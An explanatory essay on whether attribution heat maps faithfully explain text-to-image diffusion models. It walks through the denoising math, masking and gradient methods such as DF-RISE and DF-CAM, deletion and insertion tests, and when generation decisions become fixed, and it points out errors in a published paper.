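# Whether attribution maps of diffusion models can be trusted as explanations of what the model decided

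## What a diffusion model computes and what an attribution map claims

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Most current text-to-image systems use this method or a closely related one. An attribution map is a heat map that assigns each region, pixel or word a share of the responsibility for what the model produced, brighter where the input supposedly mattered more. *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) gives the usual reason for wanting one, which is that diffusion models still produce artifacts, show biases and omit things the prompt asked for, and a user who wants to fix these problems needs to know where in the process they arose.

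Whoever publishes a map makes a claim about a computation, so the computation has to come first.

### From noise to a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that much later work builds on. Training begins by spoiling pictures. Take a training image x_0, draw a field of random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

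The index t is the noise level. The number ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") is the running product of the factors 1−β_s up to step t, where β_s is the noise variance that step s adds. It starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues run t from 1 to 1,000 and increase β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. These values give the image a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96 at t = 500. By t = 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so almost none of the image remains.

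The network receives a noisy image x_t and the timestep t, and predicts the noise ε. Training penalizes the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged over many images, noise levels and noise samples. A single pass therefore outputs a noise estimate the same size as the input, with no label such as "horse".

The formula does allow a useful rearrangement. Write ε̂ for the network's noise estimate, and solve for the image:

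x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

The current noise estimate implies a clean image, which anyone can compute at any point before the picture is finished.

Generation runs the noise levels backwards from pure noise. In each denoising step the network estimates the noise and the sampler (the procedure around the network) removes some of it. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after every step but the last. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network works without the fresh noise. Their deterministic update takes the implied clean image and mixes the predicted noise back in at the next lower level:

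x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·ε̂

(They write α_t for what Ho and colleagues write as ᾱ_t, which can confuse readers comparing the two papers.) Nothing random happens after the starting noise is chosen, so with the same prompt and settings, that noise determines the image. The computer produces the noise from a number called the seed, so anyone can repeat the generation by reusing the seed.

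Attribution needs this repeatability. To find out whether a part mattered, one changes it, runs the model again and compares the two results. If the sampler drew new noise on the second run, the results would differ even if the changed part had no effect. Park and colleagues therefore use the deterministic sampler, with 30 steps. Anyone using the random sampler has to reuse the initial noise and every later draw.

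Many newer systems use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the mixture is (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε, with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the "velocity" ε − x_0. The paper argues for predicting x_0 directly in some settings. The two families differ here in how they mix image and noise and in what the network outputs. The second difference matters when comparing their outputs.

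### Latents and prompts

Few large models work directly on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. The diffusion process then runs entirely on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end.

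The model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers at each position. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, or 262,144 numbers. A heat map over that latent grid has at most 64 by 64 cells, one for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the map has smooth contours when laid over the full picture, the smoothness comes from enlarging it.

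*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive guide for non-experts, shows how the prompt enters the latent model Stable Diffusion by a separate route. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), a text encoder turns the tokens into vectors, and the vectors steer the noise prediction at every step. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly they steer it.

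The prompt steers the image through the cross-attention layers, where each image location draws information from the prompt's words. Rombach and colleagues give the rule as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Each image location supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The layer multiplies the query by every key, divides the results by the square root of the vector length d, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The location then receives a mix of all the tokens' values in those proportions. A location with a weight of 0.7 on "horse" takes most of its text information from that word at that layer, which is why people are tempted to read these weights as explanations.

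Two features of Qwen-Image-2.0 make its attribution maps harder to interpret. First, text tokens and image tokens pass through one shared transformer, with no separate layers for the text, so image positions attend to each other and to the words at once. Second, the model comes with a "prompt enhancer", a language model that rewrites a short request into a long, detailed one before generation starts. With the enhancer on, a map over prompt words would attribute the image to words that the user may never have typed.

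### A classifier has a score, a generator has none

Attribution maps for images were originally developed for classifiers. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) treats the model it explains as a function that takes an image and returns one number, such as the probability that the image shows a cow. In one example, a standard classifier detects a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep. RISE hides random parts of the photograph, measures how the cow probability changes, and traces the cow detection to the black sheep. The question of what raised the probability has a definite meaning because the classifier returns a specific number for "cow".

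An image generator has no such number. Qwen-Image-2.0 in its 40-step form outputs 262,144 values per step, or more than ten million over a generation, and no single value represents the horse. Park and colleagues identify the obstacle as the lack of "a designated target and similarity function". Whoever makes the map has to supply both. The target is the output being explained, which could be the noise estimate at step 10, the clean image implied at that step, the finished picture, or only the part of the picture that shows the horse. The similarity function compares the output of the original run with that of the altered run and gives a single number for how alike they are.

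These choices can change the map even when the outputs being explained are closely related. For a fixed input x_t, the noise estimate ε̂ and the implied clean image x̂_0 can each be calculated from the other. But the formula for x̂_0 includes x_t, so masking x_t changes x̂_0 both through the network's response and directly through the formula. A map built on x̂_0 can therefore differ from one built on ε̂ even with the same network, seed, prompt and mask. This difference does not mean that either map is wrong, because they measure the mask's effect on different quantities. A reader cannot tell from the heat map alone which quantity was used.

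### Where the maps come from

The maps in use draw on four kinds of evidence.

- Masking maps come from hiding regions of the input, running the network again and crediting the regions whose presence keeps the output as it was, which is the approach of DF-RISE, Park and colleagues' adaptation of RISE to diffusion models.
- Attention maps come from collecting the cross-attention weights, as in DAAM, a method that adds them up into one heat map per prompt word, although *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that such maps "are not ground-truth object masks".
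- Gradient maps come from calculus, giving a part a high value if a tiny change to it would move some chosen score, and they are easier to compute within one step than across the whole generation, since backpropagating through many denoising steps can destabilize the gradients, as *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) points out.
- Denoising-error maps come from adding known noise to an image and recording, position by position, how badly the network predicts it, which amounts to the training penalty before anyone averages it over the image.

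The maps also differ in what they mark. Some mark parts of the (usually noisy) image as having influenced what the network did next. Others mark prompt words as having influenced the picture. DAAM connects the two by showing how much weight a given word had in each part of the image.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Any of these maps can look convincing even if it misrepresents what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is about language models, but its terms also apply to images. It distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's computation. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

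Suppose a diffusion model is partway through generating an image from the prompt "an animal outdoors", a horse is emerging in a meadow, and we want to know what in the noisy intermediate image led the network to keep drawing a horse. If blanking out the horse changes almost nothing, because the network fills a horse back in, but blanking out the grass turns the animal into a dog, then the network relied on the grass. A faithful map would highlight the meadow and leave the horse dark, though most viewers would take that for a bug. A map that outlined the horse perfectly would be plausible but unfaithful.

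Petsiuk and colleagues had the same concern about classifiers, which can learn to detect cows by the grass around them. They objected to grading maps against hand-drawn boxes around objects. If a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road, a map that correctly marks the road loses points.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues applied several popular attribution methods to image classifiers with randomized weights and to classifiers trained on randomly assigned labels. Only two of the methods fully passed. Most of the others still produced much the same sensible-looking map, such as a neat outline of a handwritten zero, for a network that could not tell a zero from any other digit. These were classifiers, not diffusion models, but the experiment seems to show that we can't judge a map by how sensible it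 looks, because a good outline can come from the image alone.

There is also no known right answer to check an attribution map against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For heat maps, two of the most common proxies are the deletion test and the insertion test.

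### The deletion and insertion tests

Both tests treat the map as a ranking of the parts of the input. The deletion test removes the parts one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the output after each removal. If the map ranks the parts correctly, the output should change quickly. The insertion test starts from an input with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order, and the original output should come back quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two tests in this form for classifiers. They measured the probability of the class and summarized each run as the area under its curve.

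The meadow image can be divided into four regions: grass, fence, sky and horse. The measure is the similarity between the altered output and the original, where 1 means identical. One map ranks the regions grass, fence, sky, horse. The other map, the pretty outline, ranks them horse, sky, fence, grass. The similarities below are invented to fit the example.

| Test and map | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
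|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, grass first | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Deletion, horse first | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, grass first | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, horse first | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The areas are measured under straight lines joining the points, over a horizontal axis from 0 to 1. Removing the grass drops the similarity to 0.40 at once, whereas removing the horse leaves it at 0.95. The grass-first map scores better on both tests, with a smaller area for deletion and a larger one for insertion.

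The same two areas appear twice because these two maps rank the regions in exactly opposite orders and both tests use the same blank. Restoring only the grass gives the same input as removing everything else. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided this duplication by replacing deleted regions with a constant value and inserting regions onto a blurred copy of the image. Either way, the tests have weaknesses, the first being that a half-blanked image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

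The discussion so far assumes that the measure is a similarity. If it is a distance, where 0 means identical and larger numbers mean less alike, a good map has a large deletion area and a small insertion area. With 1 minus the similarity as the distance, the same grass-first map scores 0.66 on deletion and 0.26 on insertion.

| Measure | Good deletion area | Good insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, or class probability | small | large |
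| Distance | large | small |

This mix-up appears in a published paper by Park and colleagues. They score their maps with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which is a distance, so the arrows in their results table mark high deletion scores and low insertion scores as good. The table's caption gives the opposite directions, which suit a classifier. The table includes LIME, an older method that scores whole segments of an image. LIME comes last in both tests, behind a random ranking, if the arrows are right, and first in both if the caption is right.

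## Naming the decision that the map should explain

"Why did the model draw a horse?" can mean several things. In the meadow image, blanking out the grass turned the horse into a dog, so the grass explains why the model drew a horse rather than a dog. It doesn't explain why the model drew an animal rather than an empty field, because an animal appeared either way. A map that highlights the grass is therefore right about the first contrast and wrong about the second, even though the network, seed and image are the same.

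An attribution map can be right or wrong only once its maker has named both the outcome and the alternative. "Decision" here means that a generation ended one way when it could have ended another, and it doesn't imply deliberation. The choice of alternative also matters for measurements that don't involve a heat map. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks how uncertainty about an image's class disappears during denoising, with separate curves for the choice between two particular classes and for one class against all the rest.

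Both runs also have to use the same seed, as in any masking comparison. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise keeps the seed fixed when it changes the prompt partway through a generation.

### Three decisions in one picture

Suppose the prompt is "a doctor singing" and the picture shows a male doctor singing on the left side of a stage. We could ask why there is a doctor and not a singer in ordinary clothes (presence), why the doctor stands on the left and not on the right (position), or why the doctor is a man and not a woman (an attribute that the prompt leaves open).

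Each contrast needs its own target. For presence, the target could be a classifier's score for "doctor" on the finished picture. For position, it could be the horizontal coordinate of the doctor's centre. For the attribute, it could be the classifier's score for "man" minus its score for "woman", computed on the doctor alone. Now suppose that masking some region changes the picture in one of three ways:

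| Target | The doctor moves to the right | The doctor becomes a woman | The doctor becomes a singer in a sweater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a doctor | no change | no change | large change |
| Position of the doctor | large change | no change | undefined |
| Man or woman | no change | large change | undefined |
| Pixel difference over the whole picture | large change | small change | moderate change |

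The last row is what a map-maker gets by default. Moving the doctor across the stage changes far more pixels than changing the face does, so a map built on pixel difference would mostly explain position, even if its caption named a different decision. The undefined cells also need a rule. If the doctor has disappeared, the run provides no evidence about why the doctor was a man, and the map-maker should drop that run rather than score it as a change.

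Prompts often leave attributes open. The dataset prompts in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* deliberately omit details such as age, hair colour, clothing colour, viewpoint and time of day. To study such choices, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) defines a concept, such as gender, with a list of mutually exclusive options. It generates many images from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a person", has a separate classifier label each finished image, and uses the labels to find the layers where the choice shows most clearly. An attribution map could use the classifier's label as the target to explain and the other options on the list as the contrast.

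Before mapping such a choice, it helps to check how much it varies between seeds. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) counts men and women in 100 images per hospital role from Stable Diffusion 3.5. With no further description in the prompt, 98 of the surgeons were men, as were 79 of the paramedics and none of the nurses. Adding the word "beautiful" cut the number of male paramedics to 21. Nearly every seed gives a male surgeon, so the cause is presumably the word "surgeon" and what the model learned about it, which a heat map over one seed's noisy image would not show. Such a map is better suited to the paramedic, because the starting noise does seem to affect whether the image shows a man or a woman.

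### When fresh noise stops changing the outcome

A contrast also involves the time at which the decision is made. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise in a strict sense determines the outcome before the first step. Asking when a decision is made therefore requires introducing something partway through that could still change the outcome, such as fresh noise or a new prompt.

*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) studies EDM, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Khilar generated 320 images with a random sampler, paused each at 12 noise levels, and restarted generation from every pause 12 times with fresh noise, for 46,080 restarts in total. A separate classifier with 98.4% accuracy labelled the results. If 11 of 12 restarts from a half-finished image end as a horse, the image is close to committed.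 Khilar calls an image decided once 11 or more of its 12 restarts keep the original image's final label, provided that this stays true at all the later pauses.

The model made coarse choices before fine ones. Khilar measures noise by σ, the ratio of noise to image in the mixture, which falls as generation proceeds. For the median image, the model settled between vehicle and animal at σ = 2.4 and on the exact class only at σ = 1.1. On the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, these levels correspond to roughly t = 430 and t = 280, so about 150 steps separate the two decisions.

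For pairs of classes, Khilar dropped undefined cases by counting only restarts that landed on one of the two classes, and measured how often these crossed over to the other. With a limit of 10% on crossings, the median vehicle/animal pair was decided at σ = 3.15 and the median animal/animal pair at 1.52. With a limit of 5%, the figures fall to 2.16 and 0.87. The median vehicle/animal pair is decided at a higher noise level under both limits, but the exact level depends on the limit chosen.

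Restarts are expensive, so Khilar also tried a cheaper estimate. A classifier that can read noisy images scores each one as, say, more bird-like or more truck-like. At high noise the scores of many images form a single hump, and at some lower noise level a second hump appears. Khilar computed this splitting point twice for each pair, once from real images with added noise and once from images that the model was generating. Here are five of the pairs:

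| Pair | σ from data | σ from model | Ratio, model to data | 95% interval of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frog/ship | 2.88 | 2.88 | 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| bird/truck | 2.42 | 1.22 | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.73 |
| horse/truck | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.37 | 1.10 to 1.77 |
| cat/horse | 0.32 | 0.66 | 2.35 | 1.61 to 3.80 |
| bird/cat | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.49 to 1.76 |

The intervals are wide. For bird/cat, the model could split at anywhere from half to almost twice the noise level at which the data splits. In 32 of the 44 pairs with a value, the interval includes 1, so the study doesn't show a difference between the model's timing and the data's. The 45th pair, cat/dog, never forms two humps. Khilar attributes most of the scatter to class proportions, since the model generates too many horses and automobiles and too few birds and deer. After reweighting the data to the model's proportions, the model's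 timing agrees with the data's about as well as two halves of the data agree with each other.

A bigger problem for anyone picking a step from these numbers is that passing the classifier's scores through a standard S-shaped function moved the splitting points by a median factor of 4.5, even though this changes nothing about the model. The estimate that takes less compute ranks the pairs in a similar order to the restarts (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88). Khilar relies on it only for that ranking, and one needs the restarts to find when a decision happens.

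All of these results come from one dataset of small images with ten classes, and they concern only the choice between classes. They do not measure when a model decides where a doctor stands on a stage.

### When a new prompt stops changing the outcome

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) study five full-size text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. They start a generation with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at some step, and let the generation finish. A vision-language model then answers whether the person in the picture is old. They repeat this for every step and 100 seeds, and call the share of "yes" answers at each step the concept insertion success. The study covers about 800 combinations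 of concept and context.

They summarize each curve by the latest point at which the swap still works in half of the seeds. That point varies a lot with the concept. Style, weather, season and time of day are fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories such as glasses later still. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the point comes about 31% of the way through generation for a new physical trait and 47% for a new accessory. In Stable Diffusion XL, it comes at 59% for accessories.

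Görgün and colleagues could add a baby to a playground at a later step than to a bus stop, but they could add a teenager later to the bus stop than to the playground. Medical scrubs had to be added earlier on a street than in a hospital. Unusual combinations generally have to be added early, so the step at which the model decides on clothing also depends on the scene.

They also report that flow-matching models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev) lock in concepts earlier than the older diffusion models. I would treat this comparison with some caution because the two families mix image and noise differently, so the same fraction of the schedule can correspond to different amounts of noise.

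Insertion success does not quite give the time of the decision that a map should explain. The picture we want to explain already contains a doctor, and we want to know when the doctor became unavoidable. The experiment that matches this question starts with the doctor in the prompt and removes the word partway through. Görgün and colleagues also ran this deletion experiment, on two models, and found that removal tends to stop working considerably earlier than insertion does. They don't use it as their main measure because it was less stable across concepts and models. The insertion curves also have a selection effect. The researchers discard seeds where the concept appears without being asked for and, if too few seeds remain, steer the model away from the concept with a negative prompt. This gives a clean test of insertion, but it leaves out the seeds in which the model produced the concept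 unprompted.

Other evidence suggests that the main content is settled early. *CAST* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to compare the prompt with the clean image implied at each step. The score rises steeply and then levels off, and the bend comes 11% of the way through generation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. At the bend, the implied images already show the main layout. However, the score doesn't measure choices that the prompt leaves open. For "a doctor singing", it could level off while the doctor's gender was still undecided.

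### What the timing does to a map

The simplest way to get one map for a whole generation is to average the maps of all its steps. Suppose there are 30 steps and the doctor's gender is settled in three of them. Region A scores 0.9 in those three steps and 0.1 in the other 27. Region B scores 0.3 throughout. The averages are 0.18 for A and 0.30 for B, so the averaged map ranks B first, although A mattered most when the outcome was still open. (The numbers are invented, but any short window in a long schedule has this effect.)

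A map of a single late step has a different problem. By then the doctor is already fixed as a man, and the network is working on skin and fabric. Masking the face at that step will change the face, so the map will highlight it. This shows which region the network needed to keep drawing a face that was already there, but a reader will conclude that the face region made the doctor a man.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, give a reason to expect late maps to look like this. In two models, they let each image patch attend only to nearby patches and measured how much the network's output changed. It changed little near the clean end of the process. So a late map for a dog's nose should mark the snout and eyes around it. That map would be correct for that step, but it would not explain why the picture shows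 a dog.

Choosing the step at which the output is most sensitive would miss the decision about class in DiT-XL, one of the two models. On a scale where 1 is pure noise and 0 is a clean image, DiT-XL's output depended most on distant patches, and on the class label, at about 0.2. But when Zhang and colleagues added noise to finished images and denoised them again, the class began to change at about 0.5. Generation runs from 1 down to 0, so the class had largely been settled before the output became most sensitive. In the stronger model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, both points were close to pure noise.

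The same goes for maps over prompt words. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces how internal features of FLUX.1 influence one another, and finds that the computation shifts from the prompt towards the image as denoising proceeds. A word can therefore look unimportant at a late step even if it determined the picture at an early one.

Anyone computing an attribution map should therefore first find the steps at which the contrast is still undecided, then compute the map within those steps. Khilar's procedure pauses generation at 12 points and restarts it 12 times from each, so a single picture requires 144 partial generations before any masking begins. Using fewer pauses or restarts would take less compute and would often be enough to rule out the late steps.

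A map of regions may be faint even at the right step. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that during this window the class is visible in the noisy image as a whole but not yet in any small patch of it. The proof assumes that the class explains part of the correlation between distant parts of an image. For example, a zebra has stripes at both ends because of its species. If that holds, hiding one small region during this window may barely change the outcome, because the rest of the image carries the same information.

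## Computing a map by masking: the DF-RISE method and its results

Hiding one small region reveals little when the rest of the image carries the same information. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues developed for classifiers, reduces this problem by hiding about half the image at a time, in thousands of random combinations, and averaging the results. Park and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models as DF-RISE. They had to decide how to mask, which output to explain and how to compare outputs, and each decision affected their results.

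### How RISE scores a pixel

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the average score that the classifier returns for masked images in which that pixel stays visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I⊙M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies the two element by element, and f is the score for the class in question. Nobody can run every possible mask, so RISE estimates the average from N random ones:

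S(λ) ≈ Σ f(I⊙M_i)·M_i(λ) / (N·E[M])

DF-RISE multiplies each mask by the score of the image it produced, adds up the results, and divides by the number of masks expected to keep the pixel.

The meadow image shows how this works. Take four masks that each keep two of the four regions, and use the similarity to the original output as the score. (The numbers are invented again, and they agree with the earlier ones.)

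| Regions kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Grass and fence | 0.85 |
| Grass and sky | 0.75 |
| Fence and horse | 0.35 |
| Sky and horse | 0.25 |

Each region appears in two masks. The grass averages 0.80, the fence 0.60, the sky 0.50 and the horse 0.30. The map therefore ranks the grass first, even though no mask tested the grass alone.

RISE uses deliberately coarse masks. The method draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeps each cell with probability one half, enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. They advise against masking pixels independently, because slight changes to scattered pixels can change a classifier's score substantially and because there are then so many possible masks that a good estimate needs many more samples. Coarse grids remain normal practice. For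 example, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks of 8 by 8 cells. RISE defines a pixel's value in the map as the average score when that pixel is kept. This definition is slightly inexact because, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, it ignores the in-between mask values that the enlargement creates.

RISE needs only a score from the model, so researchers have adapted it to other tasks by changing the score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes D-RISE, a version for object detectors that compares detections by both class and location. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) uses a version for models that outline objects, with 2,000 masks, each weighted by how much the outline on the masked image overlaps the original outline. Both tasks have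 a fairly obvious way to tell whether two outputs agree, but there is no similarly obvious way to compare two noise estimates.

### DF-RISE step by step

At a chosen denoising step t, DF-RISE works as follows:

1. Take the partly denoised latent R_t. Draw a random Gaussian number for every element, and make a mask M_n with a 0 where the number falls below a threshold and a 1 elsewhere.
2. Multiply R_t by the mask, which sets the removed elements to zero.
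3. Run the network on R_t and on the masked version to get two outputs, f(R_t) and f(R_t⊙M_n).
4. Compute a similarity score s between the two outputs.
5. Multiply the mask by the score and add the result to a running total.
6. After N masks, rescale the total so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest 1, and enlarge it to the size of the picture.

The score is one of the three terms of SSIM, an index of how alike two images look:

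s(a, b) = (σ_ab + C₃) / (σ_a·σ_b + C₃)

σ_ab is the covariance of the two outputs, σ_a and σ_b are their standard deviations, and C₃ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from that constant, this is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Park and colleagues call it the structure term, and they leave out the terms for luminance and contrast because they consider brightness and colour differences unsuitable for comparing noise.

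The network in step 3 predicts noise, so the target is the entire noise estimate at one step. DF-RISE does not run the remaining steps, so the score does not use a finished picture. The map shows which elements the network needed to return roughly the same noise everywhere. This combines every choice still open at that step with a great deal of texture, so the map cannot separate "doctor rather than singer" from "left rather than right".

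The published formulas contain two errors that would stop the method from working if followed literally. In one, the equation for the map adds up the scores but leaves out the masks. Every region in the meadow example would then receive the same total of 2.20, and the rescaling would divide zero by zero. The pseudocode does include the mask, so the equation is presumably a misprint.

But the pseudocode puts the normalization inside the loop. If that means the rescaling in step 6, the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1 after every mask, and later masks count for more than earlier ones. With the four meadow masks in the order of the table, the final map is 1 for the grass, 0.84 for the fence, 0.16 for the sky and 0 for the horse. In the reverse order, the same masks and scores give the sky 0.62 and the fence 0.38, so the sky now ranks above the fence. With scores around 0.5, each new mask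 would shrink the earlier total by about a third, and a mask drawn ten rounds ago would have under 2% of its original weight. Most of the thousands of masks would therefore have almost no effect on the final map. Park and colleagues probably normalized once at the end, as their equation for the final map implies.

The final rescaling hides how much the scores varied. Averages of 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 become 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but so do averages of 0.5030, 0.5020, 0.5015 and 0.5005. A vivid heat map can therefore come from scores that hardly changed. CorrRISE, a method for face recognition from *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024), instead correlates the similarity scores with each pixel's mask values. A pixel that made no difference gets a correlation near zero, and it keeps that value if the map isn't rescaled afterwards.

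### How many masks?

DF-RISE masks every element separately, which Petsiuk and colleagues advised against. Park and colleagues justify this by saying that existing masks focus on specific objects and don't cover all the pixels, but RISE's grid covers the whole image. The two methods differ in the size of the pieces they mask.

Smaller pieces need more masks for an accurate estimate. Suppose k pieces each add an equal and independent amount to the score, and each of N masks keeps half of them. The ratio of a piece's true effect to the chance error in its estimate is then at best about √(N/k). For RISE, with 49 cells and 4,000 masks, the ratio is about 9. A latent diffusion model of this kind usually represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels on a grid of 64 by 64 positions, or 4,096 pieces. With 4,000 masks, the ratio falls to about 1, so the error is about as large as the effect. Getting back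 to 9 would take about 330,000 masks for one step of one picture.

Real effects are neither equal nor independent, so these figures are only a guide. Still, they imply that the number of masks is the method's most important setting, and Park and colleagues report neither that number nor the threshold. Their heat maps show areas as recognizable as a horse's head, so they either used a very large number of masks or smoothed the result. The only hint about which they did is a mention of "high-resolution techniques". Smoothing over neighbouring positions would be a reasonable way to reduce the error, but it would also make the method's regions coarse again.

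### What the maps appear to show

In the DF-RISE maps for "an astronaut riding a horse on Mars", the heads of the horse and the astronaut are bright in early steps, and the bright area then spreads over the bodies and the background. Park and colleagues report the same pattern for other prompts, starting from a bear's head or a bicycle's handlebar, and conclude that the model builds the meaningful structure first and fills in the details later. They show four of the 30 steps for each of a dozen prompts.

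The map would spread out late in the process even if the model had drawn the background first. By then, each patch of the network's output depends mostly on nearby patches. DF-RISE scores the whole output, so every element matters for its own neighbourhood and the map evens out. The spreading therefore doesn't show that the model draws the background later, although that order is plausible and fits the evidence that coarse choices come before fine ones.

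### DF-CAM and its target

Park and colleagues also built a gradient map, DF-CAM, from an older classifier method called Grad-CAM. A layer inside the network produces a stack of feature maps, A¹, A² and so on, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM asks how much a small increase in each feature map would raise the score for a class. It averages that effect over all positions to get a weight α_k, adds up the feature maps with those weights, and sets negative values to zero:

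map = ReLU( Σ α_k·A^k )

A noise estimate has no class score, so DF-CAM uses the sum of all its values, which doesn't correspond to any concept. The estimates (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (0, 0) all sum to zero, though the sampler would treat them very differently. The positive and negative values in a full noise estimate also largely cancel, so the sum mostly reflects a small overall offset. A change from a male to a female doctor could leave the sum unchanged.

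The sign of the sum is also arbitrary. For a classifier, a higher score means "more cow", so discarding negative values makes sense. But a diffusion network that returned −ε̂ would provide the same information, and with one changed sign in the sampler it would produce the same picture. Its DF-CAM map would highlight the areas that the original map set to zero.

Park and colleagues nevertheless interpret DF-CAM as showing which concept from the prompt the model is working on. They compare its maps with a separate method's relevance scores for each word at each step. Between steps 2 and 4, where the score for "astronaut" drops and the one for "horse" rises, the highlighted area moves from the astronaut to the horse. Where the score for "riding" rises, the highlighted area includes the saddle and reins. These matches are interesting, but they chose the steps because the score curves looked meaningful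 there, and they judged the agreement by eye. A count over all steps and many prompts would show whether the maps and scores change together more often than chance.

Their remaining tool produces no heat map. It keeps 30 steps but crowds most of them into the early or the late part of the process, and compares the finished pictures. Over 50 prompts, the average relevance scores were:

| Spacing of the steps | Subject | Relation | Object |
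|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 21.61 | 2.99 | 17.61 |
| Mostly late | 21.30 | 2.40 | 17.98 |
| Mostly early | 19.98 | 3.04 | 18.51 |

In "car moving down the street", the car is the subject, "moving down" is the relation and the street is the object. Concentrating the steps early weakens the subject and strengthens the object a little. The relation score changes from 2.99 to 3.04, which could easily be chance, since the table gives no spread. The test at least measures the effect of changing the process, but it can't assign a concept to a stage, because taking steps away from a stage also makes the sampler less accurate there.

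### The deletion and insertion scores

For the main comparison, Park and colleagues ran a pretrained latent diffusion model, trained on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, with 30 deterministic steps. The prompts were 1,000 captions from the Karpathy test split, a standard collection. They ranked pixels by each map and computed the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, with FID as the measure:

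| Ranking | Deletion area (high is good) | Insertion area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| DF-RISE | 0.8042 | 0.5933 |
| DF-CAM | 0.7012 | 0.5532 |
| Random | 0.6553 | 0.6411 |
| LIME | 0.5947 | 0.6925 |

The directions follow the arrows in the original rather than the caption, which conflicts with them, because the arrows suit a distance such as FID. The version that Park and colleagues published in *Expert Systems With Applications* has the same numbers and the same conflict. In their discussion, they also credit DF-CAM with the best deletion result and DF-RISE with the best insertion result, but according to the arrows, DF-RISE is best on deletion and DF-CAM is best on insertion.

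If the arrows are correct, DF-RISE beats the random ranking by 0.149 on deletion and 0.048 on insertion. DF-CAM beats the random ranking by 0.046 on deletion and 0.088 on insertion, so neither method is better on both tests.

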